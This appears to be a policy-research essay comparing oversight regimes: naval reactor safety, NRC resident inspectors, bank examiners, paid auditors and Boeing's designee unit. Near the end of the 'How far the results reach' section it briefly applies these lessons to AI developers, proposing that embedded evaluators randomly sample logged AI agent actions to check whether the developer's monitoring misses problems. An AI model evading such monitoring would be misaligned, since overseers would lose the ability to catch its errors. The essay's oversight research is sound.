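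The programme also counts near misses, such as a worker on a roof without fall protection. These rose to 51 in 2025, after four years of between 36 and 39. One bad year doesn't show that safety is declining, and the rise may partly reflect better reporting. But Mueller, Gang and Petit's summary mentions only a downward trend over nearly 20 years, and they discuss the rise only in their detailed pages.

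### What outsiders have found

GAO began its review after allegations of excessive radiation exposure, unsafe reactors, poor asbestos control and improper waste disposal, most of them about Knolls. Its investigators wrote to more than 4,000 employees and subcontractors there and offered to meet them away from work, in the evening or at weekends. They also inspected sites, took 57 air samples and read over 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports from the prototypes.

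They found no basis for the claims that conditions were unsafe, and made no recommendations. Most of the incidents were trivial. In one, a student removed the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The prototypes had never had an accident that damaged the fuel.

GAO did find one serious lapse. For three months in 1986, sailors removing asbestos at a Knolls site worked in air with asbestos levels above federal exposure limits. Naval Reactors appointed five of its own people to investigate, and they blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Knolls then rebuilt its asbestos programme on the model of its radiation controls. Decades of waste disposal had also contaminated the ground at several sites.

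The review was thorough, but it is now 35 years old and did not cover the ships. Its investigators read thousands of documents and found that some were improperly classified. They saw no sign that the programme was using secrecy to hide problems, though they had not drawn a systematic sample. They thought secrecy had contributed to public mistrust.

NASA's study is weaker evidence of safety. It began in August 2002, six months before the space shuttle Columbia broke up, paused after the accident and resumed in April 2003. The team set out to find practices worth copying, not to audit the programme. It relied mainly on the Challenger seminar and four meetings with Naval Reactors staff. A Naval Reactors official also helped write the description of the programme and signed to confirm its accuracy.

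Others then cited the study as confirmation. In September 2003 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2003) wrote to the programme's director that the study and Naval Reactors' own annual reports "clearly demonstrate" the programme's commitment to protecting the public. In slides for the board that month, Naval Reactors listed praise from outside bodies among its credentials. Several respected organisations had endorsed the programme, but some of their endorsements relied on information it had supplied.

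### How far to trust the record

Most of the programme's technical requirements are secret, and so is much of what happens on a submarine. Outsiders can't look up an inspection report on a naval reactor as they can for a commercial plant. Bad news could also harm Naval Reactors, because its ships visit more than 150 foreign ports and the host governments have to trust its reactors.

The programme can answer that outsiders have checked the parts of its record that affect them most. New York's environmental inspectors, who sometimes came without warning, visited Knolls and its Kesselring site 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990 and found nothing reportable. Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins have studied the health of submariners or shipyard workers. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, none found a cancer risk linked to radiation, and the most recent study, in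 2022, covered more than 370,000 shipyard workers. A large release of radioactivity near a port would also be hard to conceal. A hidden disaster is therefore unlikely, but none of this would reveal a near miss at sea.

Another objection is that the programme approves reactors it has helped to design and urgently wants to use. No separate agency can overrule it if the Navy needs a submarine by a certain date. Naval Reactors has partly addressed this by asking outsiders to review its designs. Either the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators or an independent advisory committee examined the early prototypes, and the NRC has reviewed later designs and changes. When the NRC worried that one prototype could release too much radiation in an accident, Naval Reactors had the prototype modified.

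The design reviews were worthwhile, but Naval Reactors requested them and could decide what to do with the advice. A better defence may be that the programme has strong reasons to be careful. Its crews live close to the reactor, and it would have to deal with the consequences of an accident itself. As the programme's director, Bowman (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy* that safety depended on central authority, clear accountability and a conservative culture. This arrangement is dangerous if the central authority is wrong, because nobody outside has the power to correct it.

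Exam cheating shows that the culture has gaps. In 2014 the Navy disclosed that sailors at the Charleston training site, including instructors, had shared answers to a qualification exam for reactor supervisors. Investigators implicated 78 people and found that the cheating had lasted at least seven years. A few years earlier, the captain of the submarine Memphis lost his command over exam cheating on board. Naval Reactors keeps field offices at its training sites, but the Charleston scheme came to light only when a sailor reported being offered the answers, as the programme expects its people to do and many others had not. The cheating caused no known accident, but it undermines the programme's claim to know how well its operators understand the reactor.

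Even if the accident record is entirely accurate, it is less conclusive than 7,600 reactor-years might suggest. Suppose the true risk were one accident in every 5,000 reactor-years, and that accidents were independent of one another. The chance of having none so far would be:

e^(−7,600/5,000) ≈ 0.22

A programme with that level of risk would therefore have a better than one in five chance of a perfect record. At one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, the chance falls to about 5%. The record is good evidence against a risk much higher than one in 2,500, but even at that rate, 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years.

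The record also can't show how much of the credit belongs to the field offices, because there is no comparable fleet without field representatives. Naval reactors are much smaller than commercial ones, and their designers made them rugged enough to survive battle. In 1991 the seven operating prototypes together produced less power than one typical commercial reactor, and they seldom ran at full power. The programme chose these designs and trained the operators, so much of the credit probably belongs to its methods as a whole.

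### What depends on being the only customer

Naval Reactors controls its contractors partly through money. In 2003, its main contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they had little to gain by rushing. Bettis and Knolls worked only for the programme, and many of its 30 to 35 critical suppliers depended on it for much of their business. A regulator lacks this financial leverage over firms that sell to millions of customers.

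| Feature | Could an outside regulator copy it? |
|---|---|
| Field staff who report to headquarters and visit unannounced | Yes; the NRC already does this |
| Regular letters from individual field staff to the agency's head | Yes, at little cost |
| A technically qualified head with a long term | Yes, if the legislature agrees |
| Demanding selection and training of its own staff | Yes, if it can pay enough to recruit and keep them |
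| Reports on even minor faults | Yes, by making them a legal duty |
| Choice and training of the operators | Partly; it can set standards and license them |
| Contracts that don't reward speed | No; the customer writes the contract |
| Control of the design from research to disposal | No; it would become responsible for the product it regulates |

The features in the first five rows don't require the overseer to own anything, but they might work less well without the features in the other rows. A contractor that depends on Naval Reactors for its income has good reason to answer a representative's questions fully. A company that wants to beat a competitor to market may answer only what the law requires, so a regulator would need penalties for withholding information to get similarly full answers.

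Reports on minor faults are probably the most useful feature to copy, because they let an overseer learn when serious accidents are rare. At a Bettis site in Idaho, the contractor's own inspectors recorded 199 deficiencies in radiation control in one month of 1989, nearly all of them minor. Managers at both laboratories told GAO that they concentrated on small faults to avoid large ones. By contrast, the NRC told its inspectors in 2026 to write up fewer minor problems.

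## Statistical studies and field experiments on inspection

A long record without an accident is weak evidence of low risk at Naval Reactors, and the same arithmetic applies to commercial plants. Take 93 reactors, slightly fewer than the 95 the NRC now assesses, and suppose each has a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year. The expected number of accidents in ten years is:

93 × 10 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.05

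That is about one accident every 215 years. If halving inspection doubled the risk, the chance of a decade without an accident would fall only from about 95% to 91%, so an accident-free decade after the cut would be poor evidence that it was harmless.

The real risk may be lower, which would make the problem worse. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, NEI, used the NRC's models to estimate the accident frequency for six common types of plant. The estimates ranged from 4 to 20 accidents per million reactor-years. At the average of the six estimates, 93 reactors would have an accident about once in a thousand years.

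Researchers therefore count less serious but more common events. One is the precursor, an equipment fault or upset that could have led to core damage. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million, the same figure that separates green findings from white ones. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024.

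| Measure | Rough US total per year | Weakness as a test of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage accidents | 0.005, at the rate assumed above | Far too rare |
| Precursors with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage | 0.2 | Too rare |
| All precursors | 7 | About half come from inspection findings |
| Inspection findings above green | 8 | Less inspection can mean fewer findings |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | Under 50 | Many involve little danger |
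| Workers' radiation exposure | A continuous measurement | Reflects radiation protection more than accident risk |

### Troubled plants attract more inspection

Comparing heavily inspected plants with lightly inspected ones would probably make inspection look harmful, because the NRC's Action Matrix sends extra inspectors to plants with worse ratings. Suppose one plant has a quiet year and receives 2,000 hours of inspection, while another has three serious pump failures and then receives 3,000. The plant with more inspection also has more failures, even though the failures came before the extra inspection.

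A plant's reputation can bias the comparison in the other direction. A study that ended in 2001 would have shown Davis-Besse doing well with little inspection. But the plant had received little inspection partly because of its good reputation, and acid was corroding its reactor head during that time.

Inspectors also produce some of the data that researchers would use to judge them. The NRC reported 64 findings from security inspections in 2025, 48% fewer than the year before, and attributed the drop partly to a change in how it inspects. Security may also have improved, but researchers can't tell by how much from the number of findings.

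A study of inspection is convincing only if inspection varies for reasons unrelated to the firm's condition. Resident inspectors reached some nuclear plants before others between 1978 and 1981, which was the best opportunity to study their effect, but nobody appears to have used it. The Three Mile Island accident would have complicated any comparison between plants, because it changed practice at all of them halfway through. GAO predicted in 1979 that the resident programme "should be an improvement", but no later study seems to have tested this directly.

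### What studies of nuclear plants have found

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to account for violations that inspectors miss. If a plant has ten violations and its inspector notices half, its record looks the same as if it had five and the inspector noticed them all. Feinstein modelled the rate of violations separately from the chance of detecting them, and allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. The model could estimate which plants broke the rules most often, how much inspectors differed, and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events.

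Economists usually cite the study for its finding that some inspectors detected considerably more violations than others. A plant's clean record could therefore depend partly on who inspected it. But the estimates rely on the model's assumptions about what makes plants break rules and what makes inspectors miss violations, because undetected violations can't be observed. The inspections also took place more than a decade before the Reactor Oversight Process began.

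Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that plants farther from the NRC's regional offices had more safety incidents and staff who were less prepared for emergencies, even though all the plants had resident inspectors. The NRC tended to send its less experienced residents to the distant plants, which the researchers thought partly explained the difference.

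In a 2025 version of their paper, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raises a plant's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. They valued the improvement at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry, or roughly $13 million per reactor. That is a large benefit to attribute to such a small change in scores.

This study comes closest to a statistical test of resident inspectors, but it compares residents with one another, not with visiting inspectors. Distance could also affect a plant in other ways. For example, experienced engineers may avoid remote sites for the same reasons that experienced inspectors do. Still, the result suggests that putting two residents at every plant does not give every plant the same oversight. The NRC could respond by paying experienced residents more to work at remote sites.

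*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examines how a change of ownership affected safety at US reactors. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and any trend they share.

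Unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors generated more electricity. The estimates were imprecise because most of these events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the shutdowns and found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It is safer to conclude that the sales did not visibly worsen safety than that they improved it.

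The study does not test inspection, because the NRC oversaw both groups, but it suggests why inspection might affect a firm's behaviour. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggested that owners who sold power at market prices took more care because a shutdown cost them large profits. She added that this explanation depended heavily on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant, and that the result might not hold if regulation became less strict.

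*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. A longer review may have exposed design faults, or it may have given the owner time to learn from other plants' mistakes, in which case the delay helped more than the reviewers did. Either way, the result concerns approval before a plant opens and can't show what daily inspection adds.

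Some evidence on oversight by outsiders near a plant comes from France, where local commissions monitor nuclear plants and inform the public. The departments, a level of local government, subsidise the commissions. In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) combined data on the commissions' budgets and on incidents that plants reported between 2008 and 2015. In a later version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, they used records going back to 1978 and concluded that local monitoring made plants comply better with the duty to report incidents but had little or no direct effect on safety.

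The direction of the effect on reported incidents was less consistent than that conclusion suggests. Bizet's conference paper on the same question, *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, found that plants reported significantly fewer incidents when the commissions had larger budgets. Incident reports are hard to interpret, since an increase can reflect more honest reporting or a more dangerous plant. The commissions also differ from resident inspectors, which France does not have. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, explained in its 2024 annual report that it wanted inspectors to share experience within a larger group and to see several plants.

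The NRC's trend data cannot be used to separate the effect of inspection from that of other changes. Unplanned shutdowns have fallen to about a sixth of their late-1980s level, according to NEI, which credits the plants' owners, the industry's own oversight body and the NRC. To estimate the effect on accident risk, NEI put old and new failure rates into the same plant models and found that risk had fallen by a factor of about four. This shows that better equipment and fewer upsets reduced the estimated risk substantially, but not whether inspectors contributed.

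The improvement has also slowed. Hunter found no overall trend in precursors between 2015 and 2024, although the total was the lowest for any ten-year period. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three of those years, which tied the record for a three-year period. Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective, but a trend alone can't show that.

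There are also too few precursors to show a moderate change in their rate. If 29 of the decade's 74 precursors had occurred in the first half and 45 in the second, the rate would have risen by more than half, but the change would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The NRC will face the same problem in 2028, when it assesses the effects of its cut in inspection hours with less than three years of data.

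### Banks as natural experiments

Banks are easier to study because there are thousands of them and they fail fairly often. Supervisors also sometimes give one bank more attention than another for reasons that have little to do with the banks' condition. Economists have studied three such cases.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. The largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts get more of that time, even when they are no larger or riskier than banks elsewhere. The researchers matched and compared banks of the same size that ranked differently in their districts, such as the fourth largest in one and the fifteenth largest in another.

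The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable earnings, and they suffered less when the banking industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or make less profit. Matching cannot rule out every other difference between the banks, since a bank that is prominent in its region may be more cautious to protect its reputation. The study is still evidence against the common objection that the benefits of supervision come with slower growth.

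*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal supervisors' ratings of the same banks. Many American banks have a state charter, and state and federal supervisors take turns examining them on a schedule fixed in advance. A bank cannot choose its next examiner, and a decline in its health does not change whose turn it is. Both supervisors apply the same rating system, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come largely from the supervisors.

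Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital relative to their risks under federal examiners, which suggests that the stricter examinations changed their behaviour or at least their accounts. Banks failed more often in states where the state supervisor was more lenient than the federal one. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

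This is probably the best evidence that an overseer's employer matters even when the rules are identical. It also suggests that some capture comes from concern for a firm's importance to the local economy, which a ban on later employment at the firm would not prevent. Its main limit is that most state-chartered banks are small, and periodic examinations of them differ a good deal from the work of the permanent teams at JPMorgan.

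Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a sudden loss of supervisors. In 1983 the office that oversaw savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff left rather than move, and the number of examinations fell for some time. The move was unrelated to the condition of any particular institution, which makes it a useful natural experiment.

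Savings and loans in the district grew faster, moved further into risky property lending, and later failed more often than comparable institutions elsewhere. The rules had not changed, so the effect came from having fewer people to enforce them. The NRC has recently lost staff too, but the comparison has limits. Deposit insurance let savings and loans gamble with money the government would have to repay, and Congress had recently given them more freedom to do so. Nuclear plant owners stand to lose a valuable reactor if they are careless.

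### Experiments on inspectors and auditors

Some regulators have chosen at random which firms to inspect. California's workplace safety agency did this in industries with high injury rates. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

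Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so employees at inspected firms might simply have claimed less often. But the large drop in cost suggests that serious injuries fell too, and those are harder to leave unreported.

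Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a similar effect for OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. OSHA had also assigned some inspections at random, and each prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of about 9%. The researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces where inspection was likely to help most. An inspection programme that seems to need more inspectors may therefore mainly need a better way to choose where to send them.

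Extra inspections had less encouraging results in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 factories and arranged for a randomly chosen group to receive about twice as many inspections as usual. Compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly.

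The regulator reserved its costly penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme polluters. Randomly assigned visits found few of these, and officials found more when they used their own judgement about where to go. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the average random one. Random selection made the inspections less useful, although it is the best way to measure their effect. It also prevented officials from using the kind of local knowledge that resident inspectors are supposed to acquire.

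The difference from California is probably due largely to what follows an inspection. Californian inspectors could fine a firm for ordinary violations, whereas a moderately polluting factory in Gujarat had little to fear from another visit. Publicity can add to the consequences. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that one OSHA press release about a large penalty improved compliance at nearby firms in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Supervisors who keep their findings confidential, as bank examiners do, give up that effect.

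### Who pays the auditor

The most relevant experiment for designees and AI evaluators also took place in Gujarat, where large polluters had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 473 factories to either this system or a reformed one for two years.

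Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Factories in the comparison group still chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers measured pollution independently in both groups of factories, so they could tell how often auditors reported false results.

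Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories in the reformed system then reduced their pollution. The limits were the same as before, but more accurate reports had apparently made the existing penalties more credible.

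The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors from a common pool. Random assignment ended the auditor's hope of being rehired, and repeated measurements made lying riskier. A regulator that copied only the payment system might see a smaller improvement. The outcome was also unusually easy to check, because a technician can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. Checking whether a Boeing unit member judged a software hazard correctly would take far more work.

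*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined the same conflict of interest on a larger scale, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory had paid for the audit, when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

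These results are correlations. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay, and a factory may have improved by the time an auditor returns. Still, the results agree with the Gujarat experiment's findings on payment and support limits on how long an overseer stays with one firm.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that inspectors who were new to a Florida restaurant reported about 13% to 18% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Part of the gap arose because some inspectors are stricter than others, but part seemed to arise because the inspector was new to the restaurant. Restaurant inspectors spend only a short time at each site, so the study offers little evidence about what a resident inspector learns over several years at one plant. But it shows that familiarity can reduce what an inspector reports, even without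 a bribe or the promise of a job.

### Does any study test aviation delegation?

No published study appears to test whether delegating certification to a manufacturer's employees makes aircraft more or less safe. Such a study would be difficult because few companies certify their own designs, new airliners are rare, and crashes caused by design faults are rarer still. The FAA also delegates more when it trusts the company and considers the design routine, so a simple comparison would make delegation look safer than it is. Boeing's alternate-week trial avoided this selection bias, but it covered only finished aircraft.

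New York State licenses private garages to test vehicles' emissions, and a garage's decision to pass or fail a car is official, much like a designee's finding. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

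A member of Boeing's unit does not compete for customers and has professional training that many mechanics lack. But the member has only one employer, while a garage can lose a customer and stay in business. The garage study therefore supports the concern about delegation but does not show how large the effect would be at an aircraft manufacturer.

The FAA could get better evidence without waiting for accidents. It could pick some of the unit's routine findings at random, give the same test reports to its own engineers without telling them what the unit had decided, and count how often the two disagreed. A disagreement would not always mean that the unit was wrong. Doing the same for findings the unit made under a tight deadline would show whether pressure was changing its decisions. The method resembles the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

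### How far the results reach

The studies agree most clearly that who employs and pays an overseer affects the overseer's findings. The evidence comes from an experiment, a fixed rotation of examiners and a large set of audits, covering pollution, bank loans and working conditions. This does not prove that ODA unit members are lenient, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that company procedures are enough to keep them independent.

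There is also good evidence that closer oversight reduces ordinary harm and risk-taking. The effect was modest: injuries fell by about 9% on average, and the Gujarat inspections achieved much less. Oversight seems to work best when inspectors know where to look and the firm expects consequences, which is a problem for voluntary evaluations at AI developers.

The results on familiarity and experience need not conflict, because a regulator can move an experienced inspector to another site and keep most of that experience, as the NRC does. The regulator does lose the inspector's knowledge of the first plant's people and equipment, and no study has measured how much that knowledge is worth.

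None of the studies compares an overseer who is permanently on site with one who visits frequently, so they do not establish that embedding itself improves oversight. They also mostly measured common outcomes. Inspections that prevent falls and burns may not prevent a rare failure in a complex system, where several small faults can combine even when everyone follows the rules. The savings and loan study comes closest to examining a disaster, but those institutions failed in large numbers and for reasons that examiners already understood.

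There are too few frontier AI developers for a statistical comparison between those with embedded evaluators and those without. But an evaluator inside one developer might have access to millions of logged actions by AI agents. Checking a random sample of them would give a fair estimate of how often the developer's own monitoring misses a problem, if the evaluator chooses the sample and the logs are complete.

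## Surveys, interviews and audits on overseers' independence

Statistical studies can show that overseers are lenient, but they rarely show who is pressuring them. Finding that out requires asking the overseers or reading their files. Designees mostly describe pressure from the company that employs them. Resident inspectors and bank examiners don't work for the firms they oversee, but they can grow too familiar with them, and their own agency's managers may also press them to be lenient.

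### Boeing's survey of its unit members

In November 2016, when it was busiest certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the unit members who made findings for the FAA. More than 520 took part, and 39% of them believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of that group more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. According to a letter from the committee, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

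Unit members blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives. An engineer in both roles might advise on a design and later have to judge it.

The 39% covers only those who answered. If the unit had 1,399 members then, as it did in early 2020, about 37% responded. Roughly 200 people reported pressure, so the share of the whole unit could range from 15%, if nobody else felt any, to 77%, if everybody else did. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but people who feared for their jobs had reason to avoid a survey run by their employer. Even the lowest figure is troubling, because it means about 200 people doing the government's work thought Boeing had pressured them.

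Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. The 29% figure suggests that some of them still didn't feel safe doing so. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, said that the company trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited and agreed with its response to the survey. The survey results don't show whether pressure changed any finding.

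The problem continued after the MAX crashes. Stars and Stripes reported in August 2021 that the FAA had raised new concerns about unit members' independence, which Boeing said it took "with the utmost seriousness". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), former GE Aviation engineer Richard Kucera described a similar conflict. He said he had to prepare engines for conformity tests and also conduct those tests on the FAA's behalf. The report's seven whistleblowers, including Kucera, all approached the committee themselves, so their accounts can't show how common such conflicts are.

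### What FAA employees said about their own agency

In December 2019 the FAA surveyed its employees on safety culture, including their views on the ODA scheme. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the House committee had to ask for the results. The results, released in August 2020, showed that many certification staff thought their senior leaders cared too much about manufacturers' business goals. This view had a concrete basis, because FAA specialists had seen their managers side with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables.

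The survey is an inexpensive way for the FAA to find out whether its specialists feel overruled. The 2020 reform act required it every year, but the FAA had not carried out the first one by November 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's Boeing office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers, so a unit member who wanted the agency's support against a manager would have had to compete with dozens of others for one official's attention.

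### The expert panel of 2024

The 2020 act also ordered an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its ODA. Over almost a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed 250 employees at six locations, from executives to assembly workers, and reviewed thousands of survey responses. Javier de Luis, a panel member and MIT aerospace engineer whose sister died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, described the panel's work to senators in April 2024, in a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025).

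The panel's report, released in February 2024, made 53 recommendations without dissent. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, leaving fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But opportunities remained, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to furlough first, which the 2020 act's ban on interference probably does not cover.

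The panel also asked Boeing for evidence of its commitment to safety, and concluded that the evidence did not match the company's descriptions. This method is stronger than a survey alone because it compares executives' claims with documents and mechanics' accounts. But Boeing supplied the documents, and the panel had no instructions to investigate particular accidents.

The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an action plan instead of the six months the panel had suggested. In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. It promised to track each one but did not say how many were complete. The FAA has since renewed Boeing's ODA and restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which suggests that the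 agency is satisfied with Boeing's progress. Repeating the panel's interviews would better show whether unit members now feel freer to refuse a finding.

### How long a resident inspector should stay

The NRC's main protection against familiarity has been a limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. From 1997 the limit was seven years. In September 2025 the Commission raised it to ten, with some exceptions, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025).

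The reason was a shortage of inspectors. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) states that having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. The NRC had faced the same difficulty in 1997, when the limit was five years. Its staff reported then that residents had less experience than in the past and that more were leaving each year (NRC, 1997).

The agency has also offered financial incentives. One advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, offered senior residents a retention payment of 15% of basic pay, plus a one-time relocation payment of 30% of total pay for moving to the Monticello plant in Minnesota. Another offered a relocation payment of up to 50% for some sites. Even so, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing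 in 2025, down from nine the year before.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) concluded that the agency was effective at keeping staff, partly on the basis of surveys of residents. Hiring was weaker, taking an average of 148 days against a federal standard of 80. By June 2025, however, the NRC expected about 10.8% of its staff to leave that year and had frozen hiring with few exceptions.

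If all of the roughly 150 residents stayed as long as the rules allowed, a seven-year limit would force about 21 moves a year and a ten-year limit 15. The longer limit therefore avoids only about six forced moves a year at most, but it lets each resident spend up to three more years with the same plant staff. The extra years are also useful, because a resident who has watched several refuelling shutdowns can recognise a change that a newcomer would miss.

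The NRC's staff argued that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. Aird reported that one of these safeguards, a measure of whether residents keep their objectivity by gaining experience beyond their usual work, was red for 2025. He attributed this to the government shutdown, which also delayed other inspection work, and expected the measure to recover. The Commission's decision is more worrying because it requires a later assessment of whether longer tours help recruitment and retention, but not of whether residents become more lenient.

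A complaint about one inspector shows how flexible the old limit had already become. After a posting at one plant, the inspector spent several years as an NRC engineer on work involving the plant's owner, then became a resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found no breach of policy, because a 2024 revision let managers approve repeat postings, even back to back. But another NRC manual still set a flat seven-year maximum, and the investigators warned that such inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. They did not test whether the inspector had been lenient.

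### Pressure from the overseer's own managers

Moving a resident to a new plant doesn't change a supervisor's dislike of bad news. The best survey of residents is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014). In March 2013, auditors invited 144 residents to take part, and 79 (55%) did. Only about half agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and only about half agreed that the regions and headquarters coordinated well. One wrote that the agency replied late to requests for help or forgot to reply.

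Residents were happier with other parts of the job. The Union of Concerned Scientists highlighted that 79% in the same survey thought their training was adequate and 78% thought the inspection requirements gave them enough flexibility. Poor technical support can weaken independence even when nobody pressures the resident. A resident who has to wait weeks for an expert at headquarters may rely on the plant's own engineers, who are on site and can offer an explanation sooner. At Davis-Besse, the residents and their supervisor accepted such explanations for years.

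The auditors also found that the NRC had no formal way of collecting resident inspectors' views on the support they received.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a more direct allegation, that an NRC supervisor had suppressed violations inspectors had found, and did not substantiate it. The supervisor and at least one inspector had sometimes disagreed, but in several cases the supervisor later accepted the inspector's position or acted on it. The NRC had issued one of the disputed violations only as an "observation", and the plant's owner had not resolved it when the investigation ended, although investigators saw no safety concern. The case shows how hard it is to prove suppression, since part of a supervisor's job is to decide whether a problem is minor.

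Industry influence on senior managers was easier to document in another case. In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry met NRC managers privately and asked them to halt experiments on high-energy arc faults, violent electrical failures that can start fires. A manager agreed with their criticisms of the test procedures and stopped the tests the same day, but the NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the interruption cost about $377,000 in duplicated work, and that managers had neither announced the meeting nor documented it properly. No resident inspector was involved, so limits on residents' postings could not have prevented the interruption.

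The best-known accounts of pressure from managers come from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim and a small team of Fed employees interviewed about two dozen people, mostly inside the New York Fed. Their *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and layers of review that weakened findings. One interviewee said of a new posting, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

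Two dozen interviews can't show how many examiners felt this way. But the New York Fed had commissioned the study and given Beim access, so he had little reason to exaggerate and the staff had some reason to be candid. His account also suggests that although a second reviewer can catch a lenient examiner, having many layers of review can wear down strict examiners.

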